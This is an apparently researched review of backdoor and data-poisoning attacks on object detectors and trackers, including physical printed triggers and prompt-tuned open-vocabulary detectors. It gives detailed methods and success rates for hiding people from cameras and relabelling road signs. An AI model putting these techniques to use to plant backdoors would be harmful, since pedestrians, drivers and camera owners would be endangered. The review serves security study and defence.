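Anyone can activate these backdoors without knowing it. The rules in *CIS-BA* don't depend on who is holding the umbrella, so someone who stands under a café parasol or passes behind another person's umbrella can also satisfy them. The false activation rates that Zhao and colleagues measured count only frames in which the backdoor activated although the rules were not satisfied, so they don't show how often people would satisfy the rules by accident.

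As a first estimate from the training data, the umbrella trigger would appear in about one image in 66 if a camera saw scenes like those in COCO. The rate would be close to zero in an office and very high on a shopping street in the rain. A person, a car and a traffic light appear together in 1.5% of COCO images, but a camera at a city junction would see them together for most of the day, and the classifier would miss the traffic light almost constantly.

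The attacker cannot easily avoid this by choosing a rarer arrangement. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack became reliable only when the arrangement appeared in more than 0.9% of the training images. An attacker who can change only labels has to find that many examples in the existing data. The method also ranks candidate objects by how often and how closely their boxes overlap the victim's, which favours common arrangements.

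Chen and colleagues created a rare combination by pasting television screens into pictures of cars. The backdoor worked 91.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 4%, but the attacker had to add images, which annotation-only poisoning is meant to avoid. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) poisons only the labels of ordinary image classifiers, then slightly edits the test image to activate the backdoor. This makes accidental activation less likely, but the attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it.

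Common triggers also weaken the usual assumption that clean test images contain no trigger. If the COCO validation set has the same share of matching scenes, about 75 of its 5,000 images would activate the umbrella backdoor. The false "stop sign" boxes in them could sharply lower average precision for that class. In the relabelling test, YOLOv3's clean mAP fell by 0.9 points, the same drop that losing 72 points in one of the 80 classes would cause. YOLOv8's fell by only 0.2 points, so false stop signs may not be the cause, but scores for each class would show whether they are. This check fails if the same dishonest company also labelled the test images, because the wrong labels would then match the wrong predictions.

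How often the *Phantom* backdoor activates by accident depends on which two objects form the trigger and how much they must overlap. A sheep rarely overlaps a person in a city, but pedestrians often walk in front of cars. A person crossing directly in front of a car could activate the backdoor accidentally if an IoU of 0.2 were enough, but would not if the threshold were 0.5. The supplement reports no rate of accidental activation.

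Frequent accidental triggering would expose a backdoor meant to hide one particular person, because operators would see the detector miss other people. It matters less to an attacker who wants general harm. A detector that misses people under umbrellas would put many pedestrians at risk on a wet day, and its owner might attribute the failures to the rain.

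## Do digitally pasted triggers work when printed?

Most researchers paste the trigger into image files because it is quick and easy. A script can poison 10,000 pictures in a few minutes, while photographing a real trigger takes volunteers, locations and somebody to draw a box around every object in every frame. Ma and colleagues call building a dataset of photographed triggers time- and labour-intensive. Pasting becomes a problem when the attacker wants to fool a camera, because the detector has learned a flat, sharp picture and has to respond to a printed object.

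A camera changes a printed trigger a great deal. Suppose a phone with a focal length of 2,800 pixels films a road sign from a car, and a Post-it note 7.6 centimetres wide is stuck to the sign. The note is 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and fewer than 4 at 60 metres. If the software shrinks each frame from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 before detection, those widths drop to 3.5 pixels and 0.6. Movement also smears the note. At 80 km/h, with an exposure of 1/250 of a second and the sign three metres to the side, the smear at 10 metres is about 7 pixels, a third of the note's width in the original frame. *DETOUR* lists changing light, printing, materials and partial covering as other things that can weaken a trigger, particularly a half-transparent one.

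### Road signs filmed from a moving car

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested real triggers on traffic signs and vehicles with several detector designs. They put a blue Post-it note or a flower sticker on the signs, and one of two other stickers on top of the cars. They filmed the signs from 10 to 60 metres away, using a Samsung phone fixed to the dashboard of a car driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. They filmed the moving cars from a drone flying 20 metres above them at about 20 km/h.

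The collection, released as *DriveByFlyBy*, has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames, shot in direct sun and in shade. Some contain no trigger. The test is much harsher than the T-shirt experiment, where the wearer was never more than 10 metres from the camera. In *DriveByFlyBy*, the camera is moving and never comes closer than 10 metres, and the trigger is a small note instead of a whole shirt.

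Doan and colleagues found that the usual method, poisoning the training set with pasted triggers, did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it had worked on classifiers. This is likely because the trigger's size varies more in the images a detector receives. One object usually fills a classifier's image, so a trigger on that object stays roughly the same size, while a detector has to process the same sign whether it is 35 or 200 pixels wide.

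### How MORPHING fills empty space

Doan and colleagues propose a different way of poisoning images, called MORPHING. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it divides a training image into a grid and puts extra objects carrying the trigger into some of the empty squares. These objects come from a separate collection that draws on photographs of physical triggers, so the detector trains on images closer to what a camera will record.

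The poisoning rate is the probability that an empty square receives an object. If a picture has 16 squares and 13 are empty, a 10% rate adds 1.3 objects on average, and about three-quarters of such pictures receive at least one. In *BadDet*, a 10% rate would affect one picture in ten.

Doan and colleagues describe the results as remarkably successful. They also report that the physical trigger works just as well when the poisoned images are correctly annotated, or when the triggers in them are invisible. In some of their demonstration videos, detectors draw no box around marked signs, including stop, give-way, keep-left and 80 km/h signs. In others, they label give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h, and cars as motorcycles. The videos show that the attack can work from a moving vehicle, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, since the researchers picked them as demonstrations.

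### A retest by another group

Dunnett and colleagues, who share no author with the MORPHING paper, later measured several attacks on the MORPHING group's physical traffic signs. They trained four detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, and pasted blue squares onto signs to match the blue notes used as physical triggers. They trained separate models for squares placed high on the sign, low on it, and in both places. They tested each model on new Mapillary images with pasted squares and on the physical signs with a note in the matching position.

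The table gives the share of signs hidden with pasted triggers, then with printed ones, averaged over the three arrangements. The first column of results shows Dunnett and colleagues' own method, which adds a penalty for the true label during training. The last two columns show data poisoning, one with Luo and colleagues' zero-size boxes and the other with the boxes deleted.

| Detector | Training penalty | MORPHING | Zero-size boxes | Deleted boxes |
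|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% → 59.6% | 13.2% → 15.2% | 61.9% → 15.4% | 59.0% → 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% → 62.0% | 12.9% → 7.7% | 4.0% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% → 85.2% | 64.3% → 54.9% | 28.0% → 27.1% | 94.4% → 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% → 65.6% | 54.4% → 50.7% | 65.3% → 38.1% | 65.1% → 35.5% |

The training penalty lost 13 to 34 points when the triggers were printed, but it still hid more printed signs than any other method on every detector. The zero-size boxes lost three-quarters of their effect on FCOS.

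MORPHING hid few signs on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, whether the trigger was pasted or printed. But its success rates barely changed between the two tests, falling by about nine points at most. This suggests that it does narrow the gap between pasted and printed triggers, as intended, but that the detectors did not learn the backdoor well in the first place. Its better results on DINO and YOLOv5 overstate the backdoor's effect, because clean mAP fell from 59.3 to 41.4 on DINO and from 60.9 to 45.6 on YOLOv5, and detectors that inaccurate miss more signs even without a trigger.

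The retest is not an exact replication, because Dunnett and colleagues changed MORPHING to hide signs of any class, to match the other methods. They also object that MORPHING needs a curated collection of objects and scenes with enough empty space. Their results are a reason to doubt that it works well everywhere, but they don't refute the original result.

### Relabelling survives printing better

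The next table shows the same four detectors' results on the physical signs when the attacker wanted a false label. "True" is the true detection rate (TDR), the share of signs that the detector still detected with the correct class.

| Detector | Penalty: false label | Penalty: true | *BadDet* poisoning: false label | *BadDet* poisoning: true | MORPHING: false label | MORPHING: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
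| FCOS | 85.2% | 44.4% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 26.8% | 94.1% | 99.0% | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 81.5% | 18.5% | 79.8% | 22.2% | 42.1% | 34.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 67.7% | 30.9% | 82.1% | 21.8% | 73.7% | 30.1% |

Ordinary poisoning in the style of *BadDet*, with pasted triggers and no change to the training procedure, put the false label on 80% to 94% of the printed signs, which appears to contradict Doan and colleagues directly. The contradiction is much weaker for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which also kept the correct label on 81% and 99% of the signs. It remains for DINO and YOLOv5, where at least 58% and 60% of the signs lost their true label and gained the false one. These minimums are the false-label rate minus the true-label rate.

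One possible explanation is that Dunnett and colleagues scaled the pasted square to the size of each sign for every method they tested, whereas the patch in the original *BadDet* was 29 pixels wide whatever the size of the object. A plain blue square is also easy to print accurately. The claim that pasted triggers fail in the real world therefore seems too broad for relabelling attacks, at least when the attacker scales the trigger correctly.

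Some of the true labels that the training penalty had suppressed returned when the triggers were printed. On FCOS, the true-label rate was 6.8% with pasted triggers and 44.4% with printed ones. MORPHING's false labels also became more common on the physical signs with all four detectors, rising from 22.3% to 42.1% on DINO.

### How much of the drop is due to printing?

The two tests differ in more than the trigger. The pasted squares were on Mapillary photographs, from the same source as the training images, while the printed notes were on other signs filmed with another camera. Some of the drop could come from the different signs and camera.

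The Faster R-CNN results with zero-size boxes suggest that the physical signs were also easier to detect. That backdoor hardly worked, so the detector's misses were probably ordinary ones, and it missed 4.0% of the Mapillary signs but only 0.5% of the physical ones. Signs that are easier to detect are harder to hide, whatever the trigger is made of. They might also have made MORPHING's relabelling more successful, because a detector has to find a sign before it can relabel it.

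A cleaner comparison would paste the blue square onto signs in the trigger-free *DriveByFlyBy* videos. The signs, roads and camera would then be the same as in the videos with real notes, so any remaining difference would come from the note itself. Dunnett and colleagues do not report such a test.

Training with the square at random positions on the sign made little difference to the printed results. The share of signs hidden by the penalty method rose by 1 to 3 percentage points on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, and fell by about 8 on DINO. Colour might matter more. With pasted triggers at random positions, the blue square hid 83.7% of signs from FCOS, while green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares hid 93% to 96%. An attacker who chose another colour might therefore do better than the printed results suggest, but Dunnett and colleagues tested the other colours only as pasted triggers.

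### Training against simulated weather

Qian and colleagues tried to prepare the detector for a printed trigger without photographing one. They first scaled the pasted face to each person. With this step alone, the trigger hid 85.9% of people in COCO, compared with 31% to 50% when the face had one fixed size between 20 and 120 pixels.

They also varied the poisoning rate. Every figure in this table comes from pasted triggers.

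| Poisoning rate | People hidden | "Person" precision on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.5% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| 5% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the gain comes before a 5% poisoning rate, and raising the rate to 50% adds little while lowering precision by three points. The rate counts boxes, so it is not comparable with rates that count images. The published formula divides the number of target-class boxes by the number of all boxes. That ratio would stay the same however many boxes the attacker poisoned, so the rate is presumably the share of "person" boxes that received the face. Qian and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with a printed trigger, so the 57.5% at a 1% rate does not predict how well a trigger printed on a shirt would work.

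Their second step is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on the disturbances that harm it most. It has two stages that alternate:

Δ = argmax [L_v − L_y], then θ = argmin L_B(x̂ + Δ, ŷ)

Here x̂ is an image with the trigger and Δ is a change to the trigger's pixels. L_v measures how far Δ shifts the network's internal features, and L_y is the ordinary detection loss against the true annotations. The first stage makes L_v large and L_y small to find the Δ that best breaks the backdoor, so that the detector finds the person again. The second stage adjusts the network's weights θ to lower L_B, the loss against the attacker's annotations ŷ, in which the person has no box. This trains the detector to miss the person even when the trigger is badly degraded. The attack requires control over training.

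The table shows the share of people hidden when Qian and colleagues applied digital disturbances to COCO images.

| Disturbance | Scaled trigger only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| Heavy simulated rain | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Motion blur, moderate (20) | 76.3% | 81.5% |
| Motion blur, strong (50) | 21.2% | 34.1% |
| Colour saturation cut to 0.2 | 25.4% | 45.1% |
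| Colour saturation raised to 1.2 | 16.0% | 38.0% |

Strong blur and changes of colour defeated both versions most of the time, which suggests that a small trigger filmed from a car may often fail. In a computer-generated scene with exactly controlled conditions, a simpler backdoor hid 12.5% of people at what appears to be 12 metres, and the adversarially trained one hid 79.2%. With the person turned by 60 degrees, the rates were 4.2% and 29.2%. All four percentages are multiples of 1/24, so each is probably based on 24 cases.

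In the researchers' nine videos of the printed T-shirt, the adversarially trained detector missed the wearer about 60% of the time on average, with a range of 36% to 78%. The average was at least 20 percentage points lower than with pasted faces. On the rooftop, the backdoor worked better in rain than in sun. This fits the researchers' observation in the simulated scenes that very bright light washes out the trigger, but three clips in each condition are too few to be sure.

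### Why the bear shirt did so much better

Ma and colleagues also put a printed T-shirt on a volunteer and filmed it with a phone, and their YOLOv3 missed the wearer in about 98% of frames. The most important difference from Qian and colleagues' study is probably the training images. Qian and colleagues pasted a flat image of a face onto people in COCO photos, whereas Ma and colleagues trained on video frames of people wearing the real shirt. Those frames included folds in the cloth, tilted and shadowed prints, and the effects of a camera lens, so the test footage looked like the training footage.

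Other results are consistent with this. The 50 frames that Ma and colleagues added later strengthened their backdoor, and the varied basketball pictures that Zhang and colleagues used in training may have helped theirs. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), real traffic cones fooled a lane-detection model in 57% of 100 photographs. The rate was higher in simulation, and the paper attributes the difference to the model not having trained on physical images. Simulated rain, blur and partial covering cut the 57% rate to between 45% and 49%.

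The photographs can't be credited with the whole difference between 60% and 98%. Ma and colleagues used a blue shirt with a bear on it, which gives the detector colour across the whole torso, while Qian and colleagues relied on the face alone. The way Ma and colleagues counted frames and chose the extra 50 also favoured their result. To separate these causes, one could train one detector on ordinary pictures with the bear shirt pasted in and another on the filmed frames, then run both on the videos that Ma and colleagues have published.

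Some triggers may work as well in the physical world as they do digitally. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin et al. (2024) attacked detectors that use thermal cameras and reached success rates of up to 98.21% in digital tests and up to 98.38% at a real junction and car park. Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so shadows and faded print should affect them less. Both figures are the best of several results, so the averages might differ more.

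The poor results with printed triggers should not reassure defenders much, because an attacker can photograph physical triggers instead of pasting them in digitally. Photographing triggers is laborious for researchers mainly because they need thousands of annotated frames for testing. An attacker needs only the training images, which numbered 552 for the shirt and 20 for *TransCAB*. Anyone with a costume can film that many in an afternoon.

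## Which detector designs are easiest to backdoor?

Ma and colleagues trained four detectors on the same filmed frames, in which the bear shirt's wearer had no box. The three one-stage detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, missed the wearer in 98% to 99% of test frames on average, but Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 14%.

Even that 14% overstates how well the attack usually worked. Two clips from the car-park entrance reached 89% and 81%, while the other 14 clips averaged 4%. Ma and colleagues do not explain the two exceptions. The dim ramp may be part of the reason, but a third clip from the same entrance reached only 5%.

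### Why Faster R-CNN kept finding the wearer

Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to Faster R-CNN's random sampling of background anchors. If 20 of 6,000 background anchors lie on the wearer, as in the earlier example, and training samples 240 of the 6,000, the sample contains an average of 0.8 anchors on the wearer. Over 100 passes through the data, the network receives about 80 corrections for that wearer, while a detector that trains on every candidate receives 2,000. The sample also includes nearly every anchor that matches a box, so the network still learns to detect people from the examples with boxes.

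To overcome this, Ma and colleagues made a copy of each poisoned image with a plain grey block covering the wearer. They added a term to the loss function that trained the detector's early layers to produce the same features for both versions, so the later layers received much the same information about the wearer as about a blank patch.

They also gave the wearer a correct box, used it to find the anchors that fit the wearer best, and made the training code treat those anchors as background. The network then received this correction regularly instead of by chance.

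With both changes, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 94% of frames on average, and in at least 83% of frames in every clip where the bear faced the camera. Its clean mAP was 79.78%, compared with 79.81% for a clean model. Ma and colleagues report results only for the two changes together, so it is unclear which had the larger effect.

Both changes require control over training. They also give the wearer a correct box, so a person who checks the annotations would find nothing wrong.

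Data poisoning alone can backdoor a two-stage detector, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it cannot. In *BadDet*, it hid most people from Faster R-CNN, and more than from YOLOv3, at about five times Ma and colleagues' poisoning rate. When more people in the training data lack boxes, more of their anchors end up in each random sample that Faster R-CNN draws. This sampling therefore seems to raise the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs.

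### Relabelling reverses the order

*TransCAB* used the same shirt to make detectors label its wearer a "dining table". With Faster R-CNN, 20 poisoned images, or 0.14% of the training set, were enough for a success rate of about 93%. YOLOv4 and CenterNet needed more. With about 70 poisoned images (0.5%), the attack on CenterNet still succeeded less than 80% of the time.

The researchers attribute this to the balance between positive and negative samples. A positive sample is a candidate region that matches an annotated object, and a negative sample is background. A hidden wearer has no box, so they appear only in negative samples. A relabelled wearer has a box with a false class, so the detector learns the false class from positive samples.

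Suppose an image has 30 positive candidates and 10,000 negative ones. In a one-stage detector that trains on all of them, the positives make up 0.3%. Faster R-CNN trains on a sample of 256, so the same 30 make up about 12%. A false label therefore has roughly 40 times as large a share of the training signal in Faster R-CNN. The sampling also discards most of the negative candidates on a trigger wearer whose box is missing from the labels, which makes it harder to train the detector to miss the wearer.

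The explanation fits the contrast between Faster R-CNN and the YOLO models, but it doesn't fit CenterNet. If a surplus of negatives makes hiding easy, CenterNet should have learned to hide the wearer from few examples. Yet the 20 images that hid the wearer from YOLOv4 in 95% of frames hid the wearer from CenterNet in only 36%. CenterNet may need more examples to learn either backdoor. The calculation also ignores the weights that many one-stage detectors give to positive and negative samples to correct the imbalance.

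The comparison is further complicated because the researchers chose the 20 images for their front views and varied scenes, but picked images at random for the higher poisoning rates. CenterNet's result at 0.5% might have been better with images chosen by the same criteria, as it was when they tested hiding at 0.2%.

### Four detectors under the same attacks

Dunnett and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. The table shows the share of COCO objects that vanished and the share of traffic signs that received a false label, all with pasted triggers, with true detection rates (TDR) in brackets. "Penalty" is the *BadDet+* method, which requires control over the training process.

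| Detector | Hidden, zero-size boxes | Hidden, penalty | Relabelled, *BadDet* (TDR) | Relabelled, penalty (TDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 28.7% | 97.0% | 93.3% (34.5%) | 96.4% (6.8%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.4% | 98.5% | 95.7% (85.7%) | 97.8% (4.1%) |
| DINO | 97.9% | 97.6% | 94.1% (5.8%) | 95.7% (2.0%) |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 96.6% (3.1%) | 92.0% (7.5%) |

With the penalty, the differences between designs almost disappear. With poisoned data alone, they are large.

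On COCO, DINO was by far the easiest detector to poison for hiding objects. When Dunnett and colleagues deleted the boxes of triggered objects instead of shrinking them to zero, the attack hid 97.4% of objects from DINO, against 35.1% for FCOS and 39.7% for Faster R-CNN. It also lowered DINO's clean mAP from 50.4 to 38.0, which a buyer might notice. On traffic signs, the same method hid 94.4% of signs from DINO and lowered clean mAP by only three points. This result is an exception to their conclusion that poisoned data alone is consistently unreliable for hiding objects.

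Their general explanation does not account for DINO, the exception. They argue that every detector makes so many background predictions that the few from poisoned objects have little influence on training, but this is also true of DINO. DINO may be more vulnerable because it learns to make only one confident prediction per object, so the trigger has only one to suppress. In FCOS or Faster R-CNN, the trigger has to suppress every confident box over the object.

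Hiding objects from DINO is not always easy. The zero-size boxes hid only 28.0% of traffic signs from it, and Cheng and colleagues' patches hid only half of the objects from DETR, an earlier transformer detector.

### Why do some detectors keep the true label?

Dunnett and colleagues suggested that true labels survive because FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to each object, while DINO matches one. They grouped YOLO with DINO. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation well, but the COCO results do not. On COCO, ordinary poisoning left the true label on 75.9% of objects with FCOS, 58.3% with DINO and 44.7% with Faster R-CNN, whereas DINO should have kept the fewest if matching decided the outcome.

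The grouping is also doubtful for YOLOv5, whose training code usually matches an object to several predictions in neighbouring grid cells. Its loss function better explains why it learns false labels so easily. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which reduces the penalty for predictions that are already nearly right, while YOLOv5 uses binary cross-entropy, which does not. If a relabelled stop sign still has a "stop" score of 0.3, binary cross-entropy gives a penalty of −log(0.7), or 0.36. Focal loss in its usual form multiplies this by 0.3², which leaves 0.03, before any class weighting. Training therefore pushes YOLOv5 much harder to lower the remaining score for the true label.

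This may also be why *BadDet*'s plain poisoning relabelled signs better than the penalty did on YOLOv5. With plain poisoning, the false label appeared on 96.6% of signs and the true label survived on 3.1%, compared with 92.0% and 7.5% with the penalty. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that the penalty repeats what the loss already does and pushes the scores to extremes, so that the detector fits the training images too closely. They infer that the best weight for the penalty on YOLOv5 is zero. However, they used a poisoning rate of 50% for their own method and the original rates for earlier methods, so the penalty was not the only difference. They also did not test their explanation directly by training one detector with both loss functions.

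An attacker who relabels objects on YOLOv5 gains little from controlling training, but an outsider would still have to supply a great deal of data. Chan and colleagues originally poisoned 30% of the images for this attack. Dunnett and colleagues varied the rate, with triggers at random positions, and judged poisoning alone effective only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only at rates above 50%.

The Faster R-CNN figures also cast doubt on the 93% in *TransCAB*. In the traffic-sign test, Faster R-CNN gave 95.7% of signs the false label but still reported 85.7% under their true class. The *TransCAB* results do not include a true detection rate, so the detector may often have reported both a "dining table" and a person, in which case software that looks only for people would still have found the wearer.

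### How far does a trigger reach in a transformer?

*DETOUR* (April 2026) showed that a relabelling trigger trained in one corner of the image mostly fails elsewhere in DETR, even though DETR processes the whole image at once. In preliminary tests on a smaller DETR, triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide, trained in the top-left corner, succeeded only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions.

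The trigger worked much better close to the corner. In a region 80 pixels square, the success rate rose from 12.8% for the smallest trigger to 51.3% for the largest. A 50-pixel trigger moved in steps of two to four pixels reached about 83%, although the size of that region is listed as 80 pixels square in the text and 30 in a caption. The researchers call the trigger's ability to work at nearby positions the trigger radiating effect.

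DETR's design may explain why the effect is local. Its convolutional layers reduce a 640-by-640-pixel image to a 20-by-20 grid of positions, spaced 32 pixels apart in the original. If a 50-pixel trigger moves by 10 pixels, most of it still falls on the same grid positions, so the features change little. On the far side of the image, the trigger produces similar features at other positions. DETR also adds a code to each position so that attention can use location, and a network trained with the trigger in only one corner can learn to rely on that code. The researchers did not isolate this mechanism, but it would explain why the trigger works near its training position and fails further away.

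Trigger size also matters. When a detector was trained with an opaque 50-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Success fell more sharply when the trigger was smaller, as it would appear to a distant camera.

### Training with many views of a mug

The *DETOUR* attack removes these regularities by pasting its photographed mug into the training images at random angles, sizes and positions. The mug's appearance is then the only reliable predictor of the false annotations. The attack doesn't require a new detector design, but the paper assumes that the attacker controls training.

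The table compares this with a patch trained at one fixed position. Success rates are averaged over positions across the image, with a 50-pixel trigger. The last column gives clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The detector without a backdoor scored 72.2.

| Goal | Fixed patch | Varied mug | Clean mAP, varied mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every object one false label | 4.5% | 82.6% | 70.2 |
| Shift every label to the next class in the list | 7.3% | 79.1% | 70.0 |
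| Hide one class | 9.7% | 99.4% | 71.7 |
| Hide every object | 16.2% | 90.6% | 71.1 |
| Add phantoms of one class | 27.4% | 99.6% | 72.2 |
| Add phantoms of random classes | 58.3% | 96.9% | 64.4 |

The gain was large for every goal, and only random phantoms greatly reduced clean accuracy. With a 70-pixel mug, the average over the six goals fell from 91.4% to 87.4%.

The relabelling figures are less certain because the paper defines the success rate in two ways. An appendix counts an image as a success if at least one of its objects receives the false label, so an image with seven objects could count even if six kept their true labels. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rate as a share of objects.

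*DETOUR* may also have used a different dataset from the one it names. The paper names COCO, but its class names "aeroplane" and "motorbike" are those of PASCAL VOC. It counts 12,608 objects labelled "person", whereas COCO's training set has more than 250,000. Ten passes through the data took less than 13 minutes on a single graphics card, which for COCO would mean processing over 1,500 images per second. Some or all of the results may therefore come from PASCAL VOC, which is smaller and has 20 classes instead of 80.

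The paper reports no physical success rates, and its main results cover only mug sizes of 50 and 70 pixels, which correspond to a very close object. With a camera focal length of 500 pixels, a mug 10 centimetres wide spans 50 pixels at one metre and only 10 pixels at five metres. Training with smaller mugs might make the backdoor work from further away.

In another test, which added faint patterns to images instead of replacing pixels, some of the weakest patterns appeared to cause relabelling wherever they were placed. But the detectors had learned to predict "person" too often, with or without the trigger, rather than to respond to it. They correctly labelled only 40% to 60% of objects in clean images, compared with more than 90% for a clean model.

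All these experiments used DETR, so they do not show that transformers are easier to backdoor than other designs. Random placement also worked for Chan and colleagues on Faster R-CNN, so varied training may help an attacker against any detector.

### Backdoors in detectors that accept text

The detectors described so far can only report classes fixed during training. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a list of categories in words, such as "cat, dog, horse", and finds objects in those categories, including ones for which it had no annotated examples. Grounding DINO and GLIP, for example, compare features from image regions with features from the words and assign a category when the match is strong enough.

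Poisoning such a model from the start would mean tampering with the huge collection of images and text its makers trained it on. *TrAP*, the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, instead targets a later stage, when a customer hires a contractor to adapt the model to a few hundred of the customer's images. The contractor uses prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

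These extra inputs, called prompts, are lists of numbers that need not correspond to real words. The attacker inserts some at each layer of the part of the model that processes images, and puts others before every category name in the part that processes text. A small added network adjusts the text prompts to suit each image. During training, one loss rewards correct detection on clean images, and another rewards the attacker's chosen output on images with the trigger. Training adjusts the prompts, the added network and the trigger pattern together.

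A small patch gives the network only a weak signal, so the attacker starts training with a large patch and shrinks it in stages. To relabel objects, the attacker puts the patch on every object outside the target class. To make objects disappear, the attacker puts it on every object of the target class. In the motivating example, a sticker on an ambulance makes the detector report an ordinary vehicle, and a self-driving car fails to give way.

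The attack had high reported success rates for both goals on Grounding DINO and GLIP, and the adapted models had better clean accuracy on the customer's data than the unadapted ones. A customer who checked accuracy would therefore see the improvement they had paid for. Adjusting prompts in both the image and text parts worked considerably better than adjusting only one, which makes sense because the score depends on how well the two parts match. The attacker can shift a region's features towards the wrong category name, or away from all the names so that no category passes the cut-off.

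Freezing the main weights does not prevent this attack, because the backdoor is in the added parts. A customer could confirm that the main weights match the official release byte for byte and still have a backdoored detector. Comparing the adapted and unadapted detectors on the same triggered image would be more informative, and would also separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the patch itself. The patch sits in the middle of the object and can cover part of it, and because training optimises its pattern, it might fool even the original model to some extent.

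### Is any family safer?

If an attacker can contribute only a few poisoned images, Faster R-CNN is the hardest of these designs to backdoor into missing objects, so it could suit a buyer who mainly fears that intruders will evade a camera. The sampling that makes this attack harder also makes Faster R-CNN quick to learn a false label, so it doesn't offer the same protection to a buyer who fears that a stop sign will be labelled as a speed-limit sign. It tends to report the true label as well, but that helps only if the software that receives both labels acts on the right one.

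Even the advantage against hiding mostly disappears when the attacker can supply a large share of the data. Under those conditions, Faster R-CNN did worse than YOLOv3 in *BadDet*, and DINO was the weakest of the three designs that Dunnett and colleagues tested on COCO. DINO and YOLOv5 also replaced true labels most completely in the traffic-sign test. These rankings are a poor basis for choosing a detector because they come from a few models and datasets, and DINO's rank changed between COCO and traffic signs.

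No detector family is clearly more resistant than the others to backdoors that create phantom objects. Cheng and colleagues' poisoned data made one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors each report phantom objects in more than 90% of attempts.

None of these families is safe against an attacker who controls training. Ma and colleagues overcame Faster R-CNN's resistance by changing how it trained, and the *BadDet+* penalty hid at least 92% of traffic signs from all four detectors when the triggers were pasted at fixed positions. Someone who buys a trained detector therefore learns little about its safety from its architecture. Training your own detector at least lets you rule out the changes to the training code that these attacks need.

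## What happens when a tracker follows the objects?

A tracker follows objects from frame to frame, so that software can recognise the person at the gate as the one who came up the path a second earlier. Most multi-object trackers run a detector on every frame and link its boxes into tracks, according to *FF Attack* (2023). A backdoored detector gives such a tracker fewer boxes to link. A single-object tracker needs no detector, because someone marks the target in the first frame and the tracker searches for it in each later frame, but the tracker itself can be backdoored.

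### From boxes to tracks

A multi-object tracker determines when each track begins, continues and ends. A typical tracker predicts where each tracked object will be in the next frame and pairs the prediction with the new box that fits best. A box that fits no track starts a provisional one, which the tracker confirms only if the object is detected again in the next few frames. If no box fits a confirmed track, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position for a while and then drops the track.

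Suppose a tracker confirms a track after three consecutive detections and drops it after 30 consecutive misses. A camera recording 60 frames a second films a person wearing a trigger for 12 seconds, and the backdoor has a per-frame ASR of 98%. The detector misses the person in about 706 of the 720 frames and detects them in the other 14.

If the 14 detections are scattered at random, the chance that any three are consecutive is about 0.4%, so the tracker almost certainly never confirms a track. If all 14 come in a row, the tracker confirms a track on the third, follows the person for the next 11 frames and predicts their position for another 30. The person then appears on the operator's screen for about 0.7 seconds, even though the ASR is 98% in both cases.

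An alarm that needs only one detection would go off in both cases. If frames are independent and the ASR is 98%, the chance of 720 misses in a row is less than one in a million. The ASR would have to reach about 99.9% to give the person a 50% chance of going undetected. But false alarms would make such a system hard to use. If the detector reports a false person once in 10,000 frames, a camera running at 60 frames a second would raise more than 500 false alarms a day.

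An event with probability p per frame takes an average of (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p) frames to occur n times in a row. The table uses this formula to apply the same tracking rules to other success rates.

| Frames in which the detector misses the person | Average time to confirm a new track | Average time to drop an existing track |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 seconds | 52 hours |
| 83% | 4.1 seconds | 26 seconds |
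| 90% | 18.5 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 98% | 35 minutes | 0.7 seconds |

The 60% row matches the average for the printed face that Qian and colleagues filmed. A detector that misses someone in most frames can therefore still give a tracker enough boxes to follow them without a break. At 98%, a track that began before the trigger came into view would end, on average, 0.7 seconds after the trigger appeared. If the tracker waited for 120 misses in a row instead of 30, that average would rise to 8.6 seconds, but more tracks would outlive their objects or jump to another person.

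These figures assume that frames are independent, but detections in video tend to come in runs. Runs make it easier to confirm a track, but they also leave some clips with no detections. If the runs in the 12-second example averaged 14 frames, there would be about one run per clip on average, and roughly a third of clips would have none, so even the alarm that needs only one detection would miss the person in them.

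### What the shirt videos leave open

No published study appears to have filmed a physical trigger and run a backdoored detector inside a complete tracking system. Ma and colleagues mention object tracking in surveillance video as one use of detectors, but they tested their shirt backdoor frame by frame.

Some of these results would still hold with a tracker. In the clips where the detector missed the wearer in every counted frame, a tracker would have had no box from which to start a track. In the worst of the other clips, where the detector missed the wearer in about 83% of counted frames, a tracker could have taken several seconds to confirm the wearer, or hardly any time if the detections came close together.

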